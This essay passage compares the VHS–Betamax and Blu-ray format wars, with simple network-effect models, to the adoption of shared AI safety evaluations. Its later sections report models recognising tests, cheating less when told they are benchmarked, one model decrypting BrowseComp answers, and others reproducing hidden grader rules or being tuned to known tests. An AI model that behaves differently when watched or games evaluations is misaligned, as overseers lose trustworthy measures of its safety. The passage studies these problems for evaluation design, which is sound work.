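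VHS's lead in several countries is also hard to explain by luck. In 1983, VHS had 75% of sales in the United States, 74% in Britain, 70% in Japan and France, and 60% in West Germany and Italy. Liebowitz and Margolis infer from this that buyers everywhere preferred VHS. But these results were not independent, because the same Japanese companies supplied all of the countries and JVC itself had signed up many of the European brands. The results therefore fit the coalition explanation as well as they fit merit.

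Lock-in did not stop a sufficiently better product from displacing VHS. According to the Independent Institute, Americans spent more on DVDs than on VHS cassettes for the first time in 2001, when four times as many households had a videocassette recorder as had a DVD player. Beta was never as large an improvement over VHS as DVD was, if it was better at all.

### Could Sony have won?

Cusumano and colleagues argue that deliberate decisions, chiefly JVC's recruiting of partners and Matsushita's early investment in factories, produced VHS's lead. The timing supports this view, because the main companies had chosen sides by mid-1977 and VHS did not lead in annual production until 1978. They accept that chance played some part in how quickly the market grew, and think slower growth might have given Sony time to recover.

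A standard has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. *Quantitative Analysis of Network Externalities in Competing Technologies* (Park, 2004) modelled buyers' choices and producers' prices in the American market from 1981 to 1988. In the model, VHS's network advantage explained at least 70.3% to 86.8%, depending on the year, of the logarithm of its sales relative to Betamax's. In the early 1980s, that advantage came mainly from buyers' expectations that VHS would gain more users, so a list of well-known manufacturers may have helped VHS simply by making it look like the probable winner.

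Park's data begin when VHS already accounted for about two-thirds of production, so they can explain why the lead grew but not how it arose. *The Role of Network Effects in the US VCR Market, 1978–1986* (Ohashi, 2003) starts three years earlier. Ohashi estimates that Beta would probably have dominated the American market in 1985 if Sony had aggressively introduced its recorders early in the competition.

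Park (2004) ran further simulations in *Strategic Maneuvering and Standardization* and found no critical mass beyond which VHS's lead became unstoppable. Sony could have reversed the trend with a large enough strategic advantage, and the size needed depended on the gap in existing users and on what buyers expected. Its actual countermoves only interrupted the trend temporarily. These results depend on the models, which cannot show what would have happened, but they are hard to reconcile with the view that VHS was bound to win on merit.

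### The coalition improved the product

VHS's longer playing time, the best evidence for technical merit, came largely from the coalition. Matsushita built the four-hour recorder because RCA asked for it, and did so over JVC's objections. Sony had already used the same method on the Betamax, but JVC's group included Matsushita, which had engineers to spare and badly wanted RCA's business.

Technical merit also helped build the coalition. RCA had turned down the Betamax over its playing time, and the simple design of VHS had appealed to manufacturers. Without a good machine, JVC would have had little to offer potential partners. Historians can therefore credit the four-hour recorder to either merit or the coalition while describing the same events.

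Research on other standards contests has the same difficulty. In *The Emergence of De-facto Standards*, den Uijl reviewed 47 studies and recorded which factors each named. Technological superiority appears in 39 of them, a community of supporting organisations in 27, and chance in 8. These counts show how often scholars mention a factor, not how much it mattered. Den Uijl chose not to weight the factors because their influence differed between contests. He does distinguish factors that affect customers directly, such as technological superiority, from those that affect them indirectly, such as the community of supporters. That fits the videotape case, since few buyers can have cared whether Mitsubishi had joined JVC, but they did notice longer tapes, lower prices and well-stocked shops.

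The coalition seems to have mattered most, though the machine had to be good enough to attract partners. JVC could show RCA and Hitachi a machine that recorded for two hours, which the first Betamax could not do. Its partners then supplied the factories, the American distribution and the longer tape. If Sony had accepted Hitachi in 1975 and gone back to RCA sooner with a two-hour machine, RCA might well have asked Sony for a machine that could record a football game.

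### Sony wins the next format war

Sony was on the winning side of a similar contest thirty years later. It had initiated Blu-ray, a disc for high-definition films, which competed with Toshiba and NEC's HD DVD. HD DVD reached the market first and was cheaper, according to den Uijl and de Vries (2013) in *Pushing technological progress by strategic manoeuvring*. They conclude that Blu-ray won because of support from companies along the supply chain and its place in the video game market, where Sony sold the PlayStation 3.

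Buyers had little technical reason to choose between Blu-ray and HD DVD. Christ and Slowak (2009), in *Why Blu-ray vs. HD-DVD Is Not VHS vs. Betamax*, compared the specifications and found that both discs had the same picture resolution, video compression methods and sound formats. A two-layer Blu-ray disc held 50 gigabytes and a two-layer HD DVD held 30, but 25 gigabytes were enough for about two and a quarter hours of film. Many consumers sensibly waited to see which format would win.

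The film studios cared more about the technical differences. Blu-ray had extra copy protection and could restrict discs to particular regions, which HD DVD at first could not. Some early films came out only on Blu-ray for that reason. Technical merit therefore played a part, though these features appealed to studios and did not benefit viewers.

In 2007, the studios supporting Blu-ray accounted for 66% of American home-video spending, and those supporting HD DVD accounted for 43%. Warner, the largest studio at about 19%, supported both. Christ and Slowak found no clear lead for Blu-ray in the number of films released before Warner chose it exclusively early in 2008. Warner's decision left HD DVD with studios accounting for about 24% of spending, and Toshiba gave up the format within weeks.

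Computerworld reported that backers on both sides paid studios to choose their format. A teaching case from WDI Publishing mentions payments of $50 million and $100 million in connection with Paramount and DreamWorks's decision to back HD DVD. It adds that Sony's executives remembered Betamax's defeat and did not want to repeat it.

The contest is good evidence that the wider alliance can beat a cheaper product that arrives first, but it doesn't show that an observer can tell in advance which alliance will hold. The economist John Kay, who argued that securing wide use first matters and that product quality is rarely decisive, bet on Toshiba and lost.

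### When several formats survive

A large coalition matters less when people can move easily between formats. Memory cards for cameras and other devices came in at least six incompatible types, including CompactFlash, Secure Digital and Sony's Memory Stick. Kemerer and colleagues tracked their market shares from January 2003 to August 2006 and saw no obvious shift towards a single winner. Sony tried to make the Memory Stick the dominant card and failed, while SanDisk sold several types at once.

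Kemerer and colleagues attribute this to cheap converters, which let users of one standard get some of the benefits of another. A USB card reader could copy photographs from one type of card for use elsewhere with no loss of quality, so someone who bought an unpopular card gave up very little. But a recorder that could play both VHS and Beta would have cost nearly twice as much as an ordinary one, and copying an analogue tape made the picture worse. A player for both high-definition discs would also have cost nearly double.

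The figures for memory cards stop in 2006, too early to rule out a later winner. Image formats on the web are a stronger example. In April 2012, 72% of the million most popular websites used JPEG, 67% used GIF and 56% used PNG. PNG had gained almost five percentage points in five months, although network effects would normally favour the leader. Sites could use all three formats and browsers could display them all, so nobody had to choose just one.

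### What JVC got for winning

JVC ended up with a minority of the market it had created. It made 15% of all VHS and Beta recorders in 1977 and 17% in 1984, when Matsushita made 25% and Hitachi 15%. Its partners competed with it and with one another. By 1983–84 RCA was buying its VHS machines from Hitachi, although Matsushita had developed the four-hour recorder to win RCA's business.

But the market had grown from about 760,000 machines a year to 29.5 million, so JVC's annual production rose from roughly 115,000 machines to 5 million, while Sony's rose from about 390,000 to 2.7 million. Cusumano and colleagues report production shares, not licence fees, so JVC's royalty income would be in addition to its earnings from those sales.

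Liebowitz and Margolis infer that both owners expected to keep some of the benefits of their formats, because both put effort into promoting them. This helps explain why JVC shared its early output and its design with its partners. In return, it got a modest share of a very large market. A sponsor that doesn't sell products based on its standard or charge for its use would need some other reason to recruit adopters on that scale, or someone else to pay for the recruiting.

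## When does theory say a larger coalition beats a better technology?

JVC's partners also improved the VHS machine, so we can't fully separate the effect of the coalition from that of technical merit in the history of videotape. Economists can separate them in a model by giving each its own term in an equation. Such models are much simpler than any real contest, but they show how large a coalition must be to outweigh a given advantage in quality.

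### One adopter's choice

Suppose an organisation has to choose between two standards, A and B. Part of each standard's value is its stand-alone merit (a for A, b for B), which is what it would be worth to the organisation if nobody else used it. This may differ from its merit to the public, since a company might like a safety test because it is easy to pass.

The rest of the value comes from other users. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) gives several examples. Telephone owners can call more people as the network grows, a common type of computer has more programs written for it, and the owner of a popular car can easily find a mechanic who knows it. The model here combines all such benefits into one number, β, the value that each other user adds. The adopter expects n_A other organisations to use standard A and n_B to use standard B.

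Let c be the share of this benefit that a converter carries across from one standard to the other. It is 0 if there is no converter and 1 if the converter is perfect. The two standards are then worth:

Value of A = a + β(n_A + c·n_B)

Value of B = b + β(n_B + c·n_A)

Subtracting one from the other gives the condition for choosing B:

β(1 − c)(n_B − n_A) > a − b

The right-hand side is A's advantage in merit. The left-hand side is B's lead in users, multiplied by the benefit each user adds and by the share of that benefit the converter loses.

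For example, suppose A is the better technology, with a = 10 and b = 8, and each additional user adds 0.5. The adopter expects ten other organisations to each choose one of the two standards.

| Others on B, out of ten | A, no converter | B, no converter | A, c = 0.6 | B, c = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 8 | 15 | 11 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 10.5 | 14 | 12 |
| 7 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 13.6 | 12.4 |
| 8 | 11 | 12 | 13.4 | 12.6 |
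| 10 | 10 | 13 | 13 | 13 |

Without a converter, B must lead by more than four users to make up for being worse by 2. If seven of the ten other users choose B, its lead is exactly four and the standards tie, so B needs at least eight of them.

With a converter that preserves 60% of the benefit, each user in B's lead is worth only 0.2, so B would need a lead of more than ten to be the better choice. Even if all ten others choose B, the adopter does just as well with A. The converter greatly reduces the disadvantage of being A's only user, without improving A itself.

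A fixed advantage in merit counts for less when there are more adopters, provided that each new user adds as much as the last. With a hundred other adopters instead of ten, B would still need a lead of just over four, so 53 of the hundred would be enough. Katz and Shapiro, however, assume that the benefit of extra users gradually levels off, which seems more realistic and makes merit count for more.

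### Two stable outcomes

Now suppose all eleven organisations face the same choice without a converter. If everyone uses A, each gets 15 and would get only 8 by moving to B alone. If everyone uses B, each gets 13 and would get only 10 by moving to A alone. Both outcomes are stable because nobody gains by moving alone, although all eleven would be better off on A.

Whether the organisations settle on A or B depends on what they expect each other to choose. An organisation that expects at least eight of the others to choose B will choose B itself, so if all eleven expect this, they will all choose B and prove themselves right. If they expect six or fewer of the others to choose B, they will all choose A. A has an advantage as the better technology, because organisations that expect an even split will choose it, but a widespread belief that B will win is enough to overcome that advantage.

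Katz and Shapiro found the same pattern in a model of competing firms. Consumers first form expectations about how many people will buy each firm's product, and then firms decide how much to produce. Katz and Shapiro consider only the outcomes in which those expectations prove correct. When all the products are compatible, there is one such outcome, in which the firms share the market equally. When they are incompatible, there may be several, including some in which a single firm serves the whole market. Any of the firms could be the one that does, because consumers will pay more for a product they expect to be dominant. A single seller is more likely when network effects are strong or when people would pay little for the product without them.

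The model doesn't explain where expectations come from. It can show that a coalition might win by persuading people that it will win, but not how it would persuade them.

### Who wants a converter?

Converters help small networks more than large ones. In the example with eight others on B and two on A, a converter with c = 0.6 raises the value of A by 2.4 and the value of B by only 0.6. The adopter, who had preferred B by 12 to 11, now prefers A by 13.4 to 12.6. B's owner would therefore have good reason to obstruct the converter if it could.

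Katz and Shapiro conclude that firms with large networks or strong reputations tend to oppose compatibility, even when it would benefit society as a whole, while firms with small networks or weak reputations tend to want it. Much then depends on whether the large firm has a veto. It has one if compatibility requires a joint standard, because every firm has to agree, but the smaller firms can sometimes buy its consent by sharing costs or paying licence fees. A firm that can build an adapter may not need anyone's permission. In the 1960s, for example, Honeywell wrote a program that let its mainframe computers run software written for IBM's.

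Owners can also block converters with technical locks. Record companies insisted that Apple sell music with copy protection, which Apple controlled. Kemerer and colleagues think this may have helped Apple dominate, because customers who had bought songs from its store needed an Apple player to use them. The record companies then had to negotiate prices with a much stronger Apple. Companies that supply films or music might therefore benefit from supporting several formats, even if a single format would be more convenient.

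Kemerer and colleagues also argue that cheap conversion can benefit the incumbent, because customers buy sooner when they don't fear being stuck with the wrong format. This is compatible with Katz and Shapiro's older model, in which total sales are higher when all products work together, but the largest firm's share falls. Whether that firm gains overall depends on how much the market grows.

A coalition that makes only its own members' products compatible increases its members' average sales and takes sales from outsiders, provided the market is not already too large. Its members have no reason to consider the outsiders' losses, so they may form a coalition even when it does more harm than good. If network effects are strong enough, however, the coalition can still sell nothing because consumers expect an outsider to dominate.

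### Paying for the first adopters

A sponsor can change expectations by spending money. Katz and Shapiro (1986), in *Technology Adoption in the Presence of Network Externalities*, study sponsors that accept early losses, hoping to recover them once their standard wins.

The example shows why it helps to do this early. Suppose nobody has chosen yet and organisations choose in turn, each counting only the users who have already committed. B's sponsor has to give the first adopter 2 to make up for B's lower merit. The second adopter needs only 1.5, because B already has one user. The third needs 1 and the fourth 0.5. The fifth is indifferent, and everyone after that prefers B without payment. The sponsor pays 5 in total.

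If all eleven already use A, the first to leave needs a payment of 7, because it would give up the benefit of ten other users as well as A's higher merit. The next needs 6, and so on down to 1 for the seventh. The sponsor has to spend 28 in total, more than five times as much, for the same result. These sums assume short-sighted adopters. If they could foresee that the others would follow, they would ask for less.

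Katz and Shapiro (1986) find that when neither technology has a sponsor, the one that is better today will probably dominate. When only one has a sponsor, that one may win even if it is worse. When both have sponsors, the one that will be better tomorrow has the advantage, presumably because its sponsor can expect larger profits later and so can afford larger losses now.

An open standard with no owner is at a disadvantage here, because a government, a foundation or the users themselves would have to provide the 5 that early adopters need. But adopters need not fear that an owner will raise the price once they depend on the standard. In the 1985 paper, Katz and Shapiro show that a firm without competitors can earn less than it would with a competitor. Buyers know that it will charge high prices, so they expect a small network and are willing to pay less. That result concerns a competitor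 with an incompatible product, but similar reasoning favours licensing, because a sponsor that lets competitors in gives buyers a reason to expect low prices and many users.

### Why a group may keep the worse standard

Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner asked in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985) whether an industry could stay trapped on an old standard when a better one was available. The industry can't stay trapped if all the firms have the same preferences and know this about each other. The last firm to decide will switch to the better standard if the others have. The firm before it knows this and will also switch, and the same reasoning applies back to the first firm.

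But firms usually don't know how keen the others are to switch. Some may be keen enough to go first, while others would switch only after another firm did. If every firm is waiting for another to go first, none switches, even though each would have followed. Farrell and Saloner call this excess inertia.

Suppose all eleven organisations in the example use B, the worse standard, and each gets 13. An organisation that moves to A gets 15 if all the others follow and 10 if none do. If these are the only possible outcomes, it should move first only if it thinks the chance of being followed is above 60%. If all eleven put the chance at 50%, none would move.

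Farrell and Saloner found that discussion overcomes inertia when firms' interests coincide, because the firms can tell each other that they are willing to switch. When their interests differ, discussion can make inertia worse, because a firm that opposes the change can say so and discourage the rest. A meeting or a standards committee is therefore most useful to a group that already broadly agrees.

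Their later paper, *Installed Base and Compatibility* (1986), considers users who arrive over time. Early users of a new technology must accept a small network until others join, and they may be unwilling to do that for the benefit of later users. An industry can also switch too quickly, because new users may choose the new technology without considering the users they leave behind on the old one. Announcing a product before it is ready can determine which technology wins, because it persuades some buyers to wait instead of adding to the old network.

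### Early chance events

Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, modeled adopters who have different tastes and arrive in random order. He later drew on this model to explain the videotape contest as partly a matter of luck.

With the numbers used above, suppose half of the adopters think A is better by 2 and half think B is better by 2. Each adopter counts the users so far, makes one choice and keeps to it. An adopter will abandon its own preference if the other technology leads by more than four users, so once either technology leads by five, every later adopter chooses it. Until then, each new adopter is equally likely to choose A or B. One technology will eventually reach a lead of five, on average after 25 adopters, but nobody can know in advance which.

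If A is three adopters ahead early on, its chance of winning is already 80%. The tutorial *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* gives a formula for unequal groups, which implies that B will still win about 12% of the time even when 60% of adopters prefer A.

After that point, A's lead grows with each new adopter. By the time A leads by 30, even an adopter who prefers B would need a subsidy of more than 13 to choose it. Arthur warns that a government trying to keep two such technologies in balance faces an awkward choice, because a small subsidy has no effect and a large one may drive out the leader.

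Arthur deliberately left out much of what happened in the videotape contest. In his model, the technologies are available to everyone, nobody owns or prices them, and adopters look only at past choices. Only adopters' tastes and their order of arrival can affect the result. The model therefore shows that luck can decide a contest without sponsors, but it can't show that luck mattered more than strategy in a contest where companies were recruiting partners.

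Not every market ends with one winner. Arthur notes that two technologies can share a market if the benefits of wider use eventually level off. Network effects can also be local. *Path Dependence*, an entry in an economic history encyclopedia, gives the example of railways. A track gauge is more valuable to a railway if more of its connecting railways use it. A distant railway's choice matters much less, so different regions can settle on different gauges.

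### Rivals in the same alliance

So far we have assumed that each user is equally welcome to the others. Robert Axelrod and colleagues dropped this assumption in *Coalition Formation in Standard-Setting Alliances* (1995). In their model, a firm prefers a large alliance because a large alliance's standard is more likely to succeed, but it dislikes sharing an alliance with rivals, particularly close ones. The model predicts that firms will settle into a Nash equilibrium, a grouping in which no single firm would gain by changing sides.

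The presence of close rivals in a coalition can keep an adopter from joining. In the example, with eight others on B and no converter, the adopter preferred B by 12 to 11. If two of those eight are close rivals, and each lowers B's value to the adopter by 0.6, B is worth only 10.8 and the adopter chooses A.

Axelrod and colleagues tested the idea on UNIX, an operating system developed at AT&T that computer makers sold in incompatible versions. In 1988 the industry split into two alliances, one around AT&T and Sun and the other including IBM, DEC and Hewlett-Packard. The researchers used the sizes of nine companies and how closely they competed to estimate which companies would ally with each other. They found two stable groupings, one of which closely matched the actual alliances.

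This is encouraging for the theory, but it is one case with nine companies, and a model that allows two answers is more likely to be nearly right. The model also predicts which companies will ally, not which alliance will win. Neither UNIX alliance defeated the other, and they merged in 1994. More generally, a coalition may stop growing before it includes the whole industry, because each new member competes with someone already in it.

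A coalition may be large enough to stop a rival standard from winning but too small to win itself. Rysman (2003), in *Adoption Delay in a Standards War*, describes a model in which firms divide between two standards and consumers put off buying either, which leaves everyone worse off. With a single standard, they buy at once. Rysman says this fits the history of 56K modems, which connected home computers to the internet over telephone lines in the late 1990s. Simcoe and Watson (2019), in *Forking, Fragmentation, and Splintering*, point out that although theory suggests markets may tip towards one standard, lasting incompatibility is common. Their cases include railway gauges, operating systems and instant messaging.

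### What helps a sponsor to win

Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian write in *The Art of Standards Wars* that most companies in a standards war take part as alliance members or customers rather than as leading combatants. They list seven assets that help a company win: control over an existing base of users, intellectual property rights, the ability to innovate, being first to market, manufacturing ability, strength in complementary products (such as films for a video recorder), and brand name and reputation.

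Several of these correspond to terms in the model. An existing base of users gives a standard a higher starting n. Innovation raises stand-alone merit, and efficient manufacturing has a similar effect by lowering the price. Complementary products make each new user more valuable to the rest. Reputation works through expectations, since people join a standard sooner if they believe its sponsor usually succeeds. Intellectual property matters partly because its owner can stop others from building a converter.

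The list is a guide for managers and doesn't measure each asset's value. No single company needs every asset, because a coalition can pool them, as JVC did when it relied on Matsushita's factories. So ten members that all bring the same asset may be less useful than four that bring different ones, although the simple model includes only the number of members.

*Waging a Standards War*, a chapter of Information Rules, distinguishes standards wars that end in a truce, as with modems, from those that end in a duopoly, as in video games, and those fought to the death. A sponsor with only some of the seven assets might sensibly aim for a truce.

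### The conditions for a coalition to win

A coalition behind the worse technology can win only if A's advantage in merit is smaller than β(1 − c) times the number of other adopters. Otherwise the last adopter would choose A even if everyone else had joined the coalition. Changing one number at a time in the example shows how quickly this limit is reached.

| Change to the example | Lead B needs | Others B needs, out of ten |
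|---|---|---|
| None (a = 10, b = 8, β = 0.5, c = 0) | More than 4 | 8 |
| Stronger network effect (β = 1) | More than 2 | 7 |
| Weaker network effect (β = 0.2) | More than 10 | Impossible |
| Partial converter (c = 0.5) | More than 8 | 10 |
| Better converter (c = 0.6) | More than 10 | Impossible |
| Smaller gap in merit (a = 9) | More than 2 | 7 |
| Larger gap in merit (a = 13) | More than 10 | Impossible |

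The coalition can therefore win when network effects are strong, conversion is costly and the difference in merit is small. But it may still lose, because everyone choosing A remains a stable outcome in every row of the table. The coalition also needs to make people expect B to win, and the most reliable way is to have anchors, early and committed members whom others can already count.

A coalition's strength depends on how committed its members are as well as how many it has. If five organisations have irrevocably adopted B before anyone else chooses, B has a lead of five, and the next adopter will join them. If they have only announced their support, and others think each announcement has an even chance of leading to adoption, the expected lead is two and a half, which is too small to attract the next adopter. B would need nine such announcements to do so. A public statement of support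 is easy to make and to withdraw, whereas a company that has rebuilt its factory or rewritten its procedures around a standard would lose money by leaving.

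## Do safety evaluations reward shared adoption as videotape did?

A coalition can win with a worse standard when network effects are strong, conversion between standards is costly and the difference in quality is small. Videotape came close to meeting these conditions. Safety evaluations meet some of them better than others, and a set of test questions can even lose value as more organisations use it.

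### What adopters gain from one another

Several kinds of organisation might adopt an evaluation standard. Developers run tests, third-party evaluators repeat or check them, and regulators, insurers and corporate customers mostly use the results.

The people who use evaluation results gain most from being able to compare them. Anthropic's safeguards, for example, made Claude Fable 5 refuse some questions on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When the testing company Vals AI let an older Claude model answer the refused questions, Fable 5 scored 93% and came second. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when Vals AI counted refusals as failures, the model scored 56% and came 94th. Either rule is defensible, but a regulator comparing two developers needs to know that both used the same one.

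Insurers would gain even more from wide adoption. To learn whether a low score goes with fewer claims, an insurer would need scores and losses from many companies, and scores from different tests would be hard to combine. With a shared test, a corporate customer could compare suppliers without running its own tests. Regulators' interest is probably growing too, since CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes policymakers increasingly turning to evaluators.

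The main benefits for evaluators are reusable code and shared expertise. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that measures how well models can tell a test from real use. The tool works with any test written for Inspect, the UK AISI software, so nobody has to rebuild it for each one. Evaluators who share a test can also learn from the flaws that others find in it. An auditor who uses one procedure for ten clients learns it only once, which should make each audit cheaper.

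Developers gain less from one another's adoption of a shared evaluation than videotape users did from a shared format. A developer might save money if one report satisfied several customers and regulators, but it gets little direct benefit when a competitor runs the same test, and it may not want the two results compared.

### Why adopters can stay apart

A household that had bought a Betamax was unlikely to buy a VHS recorder as well, but a developer can run several test suites on the same model with some extra computing power and staff time. An open standard can therefore gain users without displacing its rivals, as PNG did on websites that kept using JPEG and GIF. Evaluations that use expert panels are a partial exception because qualified specialists are scarce.

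The choice of threshold becomes exclusive when deciding whether to release the model. The developer can report scores against three different thresholds, but if the model meets some and not others, one has to take priority.

Some results are also easy to convert. Anyone with a record of Fable 5's refusals can calculate its score under either of Vals AI's rules, and a short program can usually turn one result format into another. Verdicts are much harder to convert. Anthropic's judgement that a model doesn't reach CB-2, its higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons, doesn't show whether the model would cross a competitor's threshold, because the competitor may have defined the danger differently.

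Safety evaluation also lacks a group like film renters, who gained from each new VHS owner. Someone who asks Claude a question gets the same answer whether or not OpenAI uses Anthropic's tests. Corporate customers care more about testing, but a company choosing between two suppliers can read a report on each, even if the tests differ.

Much of the benefit of a good safety test goes to people who neither build nor buy AI models. Suppose a shared test costs 10 to develop and is worth 2 to each of eleven organisations. Together they gain 22, so the test is worth developing, but none of them would pay for it alone and each would prefer that another did. If instead each organisation gains only 0.5 and the public gains the other 16.5, then even if all eleven cooperated, their gain of 5.5 would not cover the cost, and a government or charity would have to pay the rest.

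### How published questions leak

Wider use can make a test worse, whereas a VHS recorder worked just as well when more people owned one. Once a test is public, users discuss it in papers, blog posts and GitHub issues (public threads about software). Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes answers leaking onto the web this way. Developers train models on text from the web, so they may train on the answers too. A model with a search tool can also find the answers during the test.

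Even questions kept off the web can end up in a model's training data. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, points out that an evaluator who tests a company's model over the internet has to send each question to that company, which could store it and later train on it. Developers can delete exact copies from their training data, but *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that paraphrases, fragments of solutions and text generated by other models may remain and still point to the answer.

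The more widely an evaluation is adopted, the more its questions are discussed and copied, and the more likely they are to leak. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that how much a score reveals depends partly on the test's age and exposure. The hardest questions tend to stay useful longest because specialists write them in controlled settings and fewer people circulate them.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) measured leakage in four base models, which have not yet been trained to act as useful assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a question, then let it keep writing after it answered. They counted a leak only if the model wrote another question from the same test that was not in its input, along with the answer. They also recalculated each model's average score over 20 tests, giving no credit for leaked questions.

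| Base model | Leakage of HumanEval, a programming test | Average score | Average with no credit for leaked questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

ERNIE-5.5-Flash, made by the Chinese company Baidu, fell from first place to last. It even reproduced a spelling mistake from one of the original problems. The adjustment is harsh, because a model might have solved some leaked questions without having seen them. But *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) also found a large effect in a controlled experiment. A model whose training included six whole tests, repeated three times, scored 10.8 percentage points higher on average than one trained on clean data.

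Wide use doesn't make leakage inevitable. None of the four base models reproduced a complete question from HellaSwag, PIQA or MATH-500, which are also public tests. All of these tests measure general abilities, so they don't show how often safety tests leak.

The effect of a leak on safety depends on what the test measures. A model trained on leaked questions about weapons may look more dangerous than it is, which could delay its release unnecessarily. If the leaked test measures good behaviour, the model may learn the approved responses and look safer than it is.

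### Tuning to a known test

A developer can raise its score without training on the test's questions by writing similar ones, copying the expected answer format or guessing what the grader rewards. This sometimes teaches the model a real skill, but the skill is of little use if it disappears when the task changes slightly.

Lo and Lo checked for tuning by altering the requirements or starting code of 89 familiar programming tasks. When *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison, the success rates of two Chinese models fell, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's from 83.8% to 68.0%. The altered tasks might be harder, so tuning may not explain the whole drop.

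Kimi-K3.1-Pro also showed more direct signs of familiarity with a test. One task was to harmonise a melody in the style of Bach. When the researchers asked the model to list its instructions, its list included the exact vocal ranges that the grading program checked, which were not in the instructions. When it was solving tasks normally, its output included hidden rules of this kind on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. Schaeffer and Räuker, who first reported the behaviour, found that the model kept following such a rule even after they edited the task to contradict it.

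A safety standard would face the same pressure if a good score helped a developer release a model. A developer could train a model so that it refuses the kinds of request in a known test but still helps with similar requests in a different form. The more weight regulators and customers gave the test, the more a developer would gain from doing this.

### Models that recognise a test

Models can often tell when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Li and colleagues showed 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use and asked which were which. They scored each model by how often it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would give 0.50, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model scored highest in each of the three families of closed models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The researchers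 treat these scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, because they asked the models directly.

In June, Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level in a few months.

The rate at which models mention being tested is a less reliable measure. Forkast reports that Apollo Research found such remarks in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may detect fewer tests, or it may just mention them less often.

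A model's recognition that it is being tested matters only if it changes behaviour, and the evidence on this is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports Knecht and colleagues' finding that saying they are in a test has little effect on what reasoning models do. But when Anthropic suppressed one internal representation of being tested in Claude Opus 4.6, misaligned behaviour increased moderately. The system card that Ivanov quotes in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* also reports that Apollo found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests of that model, but saw so much evaluation awareness that it expected to learn little without substantial further experiments.

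Newer models may react more strongly to being told that they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment that added one line telling the model its environment was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used one artificial environment, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

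Anthropic's own audit supports the same conclusion. It linked evaluation awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little indication of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

It is hard to guess whether a model's awareness of being tested will raise or lower its score. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for moved the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was correct.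 Evaluators therefore can't correct for awareness by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

A shared public test is probably easier to recognise than a private one, because a model may have read about it in training. In some runs of BrowseComp, a test of web research, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking and then decrypted the answers. The encryption was meant to protect the answers, but a capable model could find them once it knew what to look for.

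### Public rules and secret questions

As a partial remedy, Truong and colleagues propose publishing a test's design, so that outsiders can criticise it, and keeping its content secret. The design covers what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. The content is the questions, the answers and the scoring method.

The SAT, an American university entrance exam, already works roughly this way. Its owner publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades, but keeps questions that are still in use confidential. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has tested face recognition in a similar way, running every company's system on the same secret images and publishing the results.

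AI developers also don't want evaluators to copy their models. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argued that both sides need protection and that existing methods did particularly little to protect evaluators. Google DeepMind tested a solution in August 2026, which Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) describe in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. The pilot put the model and the questions in a protected computing environment on Google's cloud. This kept Google from seeing the questions and the evaluators from seeing the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

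Two evaluators took part in the 2026 pilot. AVERI used unreleased questions from the industry consortium MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. OpenMined, which made the software, had tried an earlier version with Anthropic and UK AISI in 2024, but only on an old public model and public questions. The pilot used a proprietary model and unreleased questions, though the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, was small.

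If the method works for larger models, many developers could take the same test without seeing the questions, and wider adoption would do much less damage. But any organisation that holds the questions could leak them, so the number of holders would have to stay small. An open standard of this kind needs a custodian that other users trust. Truong and colleagues warn that a private custodian that sells services to developers might shape a test to suit its clients. With the questions hidden, outsiders would also find it harder to notice a badly written one.

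Keeping the questions secret does little to stop developers from tuning models to the test, because a published design helps them write similar questions. It may not stop models from recognising a test either, since a new question can still look like one. Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that if a model's behaviour depends on what a test appears to be for, publishing a standard's purpose could change the scores even if every question stayed secret.

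### Can anyone tell which test is better?

RCA could see that a one-hour tape was too short for a film or a football game. Developers and evaluators have no equally simple way to compare two safety tests. Abdu and Jacobs give the example of GPT-4 passing the American bar exam, which is different from practising law. A biology test has the same weakness if answering its questions is different from helping someone make a weapon.

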